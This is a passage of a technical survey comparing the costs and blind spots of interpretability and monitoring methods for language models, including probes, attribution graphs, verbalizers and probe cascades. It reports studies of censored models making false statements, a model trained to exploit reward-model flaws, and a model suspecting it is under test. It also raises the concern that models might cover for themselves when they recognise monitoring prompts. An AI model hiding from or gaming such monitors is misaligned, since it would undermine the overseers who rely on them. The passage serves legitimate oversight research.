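Attribution graphs take a lot of computation, both to train the transcoder they rely on and to make each graph. The developers of the cross-layer transcoder estimate that training one for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100. To make a graph, researchers then run a backward pass for each feature they trace, which computes how that feature depends on earlier activations. With 5,000 features, one graph would take nearly two minutes, and graphs for all 15 claims in the answer would take nearly half an hour, while the model could write the answer in seconds.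 People would then have to label and group the features. At Lindsey and colleagues' success rate of about a quarter, the graphs would be informative for about four of the 15 claims.

Using neurons avoids having to train a transcoder. The method that Arora and colleagues prefer also scores all the neurons for one output with a single backward pass, while the usual method took ten in their setup. The answer therefore needs 15 passes, which probably take less than a second of computing, although tracing links between neurons takes more.

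A verbalizer is too slow for this task even with unlimited hardware. The one built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues writes about 500 tokens per activation, which is longer than the whole answer, so at the model's speed it would still be describing the first claim when the answer ended. Describing one activation per claim takes 7,500 tokens, and describing every token of the answer at one layer takes 200,000. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage of the verbalizer's training took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about 580 GPU-hours.

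Khatri measured what happens when a probe is slower than the model. A deliberately slow probe took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as GPT-2 took to write a token on the laptop. When the system skipped activations to keep up, it lost about half of them. When it waited for the probe instead, the model wrote at less than half its normal speed. Skipping activations is risky for matching claims because the lost ones may include those in which the answer became fixed.

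The simplest alternative is to ask the model about each claim. Tillman and Mossing point out that the number of tokens the model must process depends on whether the questions come before or after the conversation. Suppose the conversation is R tokens long and there are N questions of s tokens each. If each question comes before the conversation, the model has to process the conversation again for every question, for a total of N(R + s) tokens. If the questions come after it, the model can process the conversation once and reuse the result, which reduces the total to R + Ns. With R = 600, s = 40 and N = 15, the totals are 9,600 and 1,200 tokens.

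| Method | Needed beforehand | Can unforeseen propositions appear? | Tests causal use? | One-time cost | Running cost for 15 claims | Human labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth probe | The proposition, labeled examples | No | No | Hundreds or thousands of labels | Negligible, or 600 extra tokens with contrast pairs | Labeling |
| Asking the model, with or without a probe | The proposition | No | No | None, or labels for the probe | About 1,200 tokens | Wording the questions |
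| Concept dictionary | A dictionary that contains the concept | Only concepts | No | Training on billions of tokens | 1% extra work at one layer, 27% at all layers | Interpreting features |
| Jacobian lens | Nothing specific | Only single words | No | Hours to two days on one GPU | 10% extra work per layer | Interpreting word lists |
| Attribution graph | The decisive word of each claim | Only concepts and links | Estimates it | About 3,800 GPU-hours | Nearly half a GPU-hour | Labeling and grouping features |
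| Neuron attribution | The decisive word of each claim | Only what people can infer from neurons | Estimates it | None | 15 backward passes, more for links | Interpreting neurons |
| Verbalizer | Nothing specific | Yes | Only if someone edits the description | About 580 GPU-hours for a larger model, plus a warm start | 7,500 to 200,000 tokens | Checking for false statements |

Interventions to confirm a cause take additional compute. If each claim has four candidate causes and researchers test every combination of them, they need 16 conditions per claim, or 240 for an answer with 15 claims. If the model rewrites each claim 20 times per condition, it writes about 130,000 tokens, more than 300 times the length of the original answer.

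### Prompts, dictionaries and plain probes on different budgets

Tillman and Mossing compared several ways of monitoring GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence and positive movie reviews, and to tell whether GPT-4o had answered difficult factual questions correctly. One method, the *prompted probe*, adds a question after a passage, such as whether the passage contains violence, and applies a probe to the model's activation at the last token. The others were plain probes, probes on dictionary features, and the model's own yes-or-no answer.

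Prompted probes generally needed the fewest labels. With enough labels, any of the three kinds of probe could beat the model's own answer, and on the factual questions all of them beat it by a wide margin. Tillman and Mossing's advice depends on the budget:

- With few labels but plenty of computing power while the system runs, asking the model is a good baseline.
- With many labels, prompted probes are a good choice if the system can afford the extra processing.
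- If it can't, but there is a budget for training in advance, dictionary probes may be best.
- With little computing power at either stage, plain probes are reasonable and improve considerably with more labels.

Tillman and Mossing acknowledge that their results favor dictionaries more than those of Kantamneni and colleagues did. But in one of their tests, dictionary probes trained on English generalized poorly to other languages. Asking the model might also work better than it did here, because they spent little effort on the prompts and did not let the model reason first.

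Three of the four tasks are about what a text contains. The fourth, which asks factual questions, gives only indirect evidence of whether a model believes its claims, because a model may believe a wrong answer. None of the tasks is about the basis of a claim.

### Asking censored models to check themselves

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two Qwen3 models from China that often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Nobody had trained these models to lie for an experiment. They sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the relevant knowledge.

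In March 2026, the researchers reported that these two models could judge their own responses well when the prompt attributed the responses to another model. Both were nearly as accurate as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model that served as an upper bound. They were less reliable when asked directly whether their last response had contained anything inaccurate. The 32-billion-parameter model flagged more truthful responses as inaccurate than before, and the 8-billion-parameter model flagged truthful responses more often than false ones. Probes trained on 306 contrast pairs about unrelated facts came close to the self-judgments in the smaller model but did worse in the larger one.

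The study addresses only the first question about a claim, whether the model represents it as true, and does so only for whole responses. Casademunt and colleagues also excluded responses on which their measures of honesty disagreed, which probably made the task easier. As with contrast pairs, the model may have recognized the falsehood only when asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a follow-up question relies on the model to answer honestly.

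Tillman and Mossing worry that a model might learn to cover for itself when it recognizes a monitoring prompt. The censored models showed little sign of this when the response seemed to come from another model. But even an honest self-judgment would not show what a claim was based on, and neither would a truth probe's score.

### What a fast method can still miss

A fast method doesn't help if it can't express the basis for a claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit flaws in *reward models*, which score answers during training. The model had been trained on a fictional study of these flaws. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the study, reward models gave such recipes higher scores. A dictionary trained on general text revealed the chocolate habit but not the idea of flawed reward models.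 The output of a verbalizer trained on general text did mention that idea. But the verbalizer had an advantage, because it started as a copy of the altered model and so already had the fictional study in its weights.

The choice of layer mattered too. Verbalizers' descriptions of a later layer mentioned some of the model's habits but not the flawed reward models behind them. The Jacobian lens is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In Spanioli and David's experiments, small sets of dictionary features classified texts with 72.8% accuracy using one layer at the last token, 77.1% using all 42 layers, and 79.3% after also adding earlier tokens.

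Reading only some tokens takes less compute, but it can miss even what a response states openly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 tokens per response to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. In one test involving blackmail, this method detected suspicion less often than the model stated it, because the statements were a small part of responses thousands of tokens long. Even descriptions of tokens next to a statement did not mention the suspicion. If a basis were visible at only three tokens of the 400-token museum answer, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about two-thirds of the time.

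Some claims have many small causes. "The museum is one of the cheapest in the city" might rest on the prices of 40 museums. If all 40 contributed equally, each would account for 2.5%, and none would stand out in a graph. Claims about relations are also harder to check with a few features. Spanioli and David's compact rules, which use about four features each, beat a probe on the full dictionary by 2.6 percentage points on tasks such as detecting spam, but did 5.6 points worse than the probe on tasks that required relating sentences or concepts to each other.

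Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Averaging over tokens can dilute a signal that occurs in only a small part of the text, so they used the highest-scoring token instead, which helped. Training on long prompts also worked, but it raised training costs more than tenfold.

Suppose the closure notice appeared 10,000 tokens before the museum claim. Describing every token in between would take about 5 million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider verbalizers impractical beyond roughly that distance. A complete graph would include about 2 million active features. Attention may have carried the information forward to the claim, so reading only the activations there might find it with much less computation, but those activations might represent the closure without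 its source. If someone already suspects the notice, deleting it and rerunning the conversation takes less computation than describing every token or building the complete graph.

### Using a cheap method to select claims

The obvious compromise is to run a cheap method on every claim and a costly one on a few. Kramár and colleagues used such a *cascade* to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. If s is the probe's score and τ₁ and τ₂ are two thresholds, the verdict is

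- harmless if s ≤ τ₁,
- the language model's verdict if τ₁ < s < τ₂,
- harmful if s ≥ τ₂.

One cascade of a probe and a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. McKenzie and colleagues also found that, for a given amount of computing, combining the two detected conversations that could lead to serious harm better than either did alone. Probes and language models seem to make different mistakes, so a second opinion helps in uncertain cases.

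But the second stage can't correct a confident mistake by the first. A harmful request that scores below τ₁ never reaches the language model. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the best language model detected 55%.

Suppose a truth probe performs equally well on 15,000 claims from 1,000 answers, and the model disbelieves 300 of those claims. The probe flags 129 of the 300, along with 147 false alarms. Graphs for these 276 claims take about eight GPU-hours, compared with 450 for all 15,000. But the probe misses the other 171 disbelieved claims, so they get no graphs. If attribution is correct for 90% of the 129, the system explains 116 of the 300, and even perfect attribution could not raise that above 129. A looser threshold would catch more disbelieved claims, but at a false-alarm rate of 30% the graphs would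 take more than 130 GPU-hours.

A second kind of miss would remain even with a better probe. If the model believes the museum is closed but says so only to agree with the user, an accurate truth probe scores the claim highly, so the system doesn't select it for attribution.

Random checks can reveal both kinds of miss. In the example, computing graphs for 300 claims chosen at random from those the probe did not flag would take another nine GPU-hours. The sample should include three or four of the disbelieved claims, and might include some that the model believed but made only to agree with the user. This gives an estimate of how often the first stage fails, provided that the attribution method can detect these failures.
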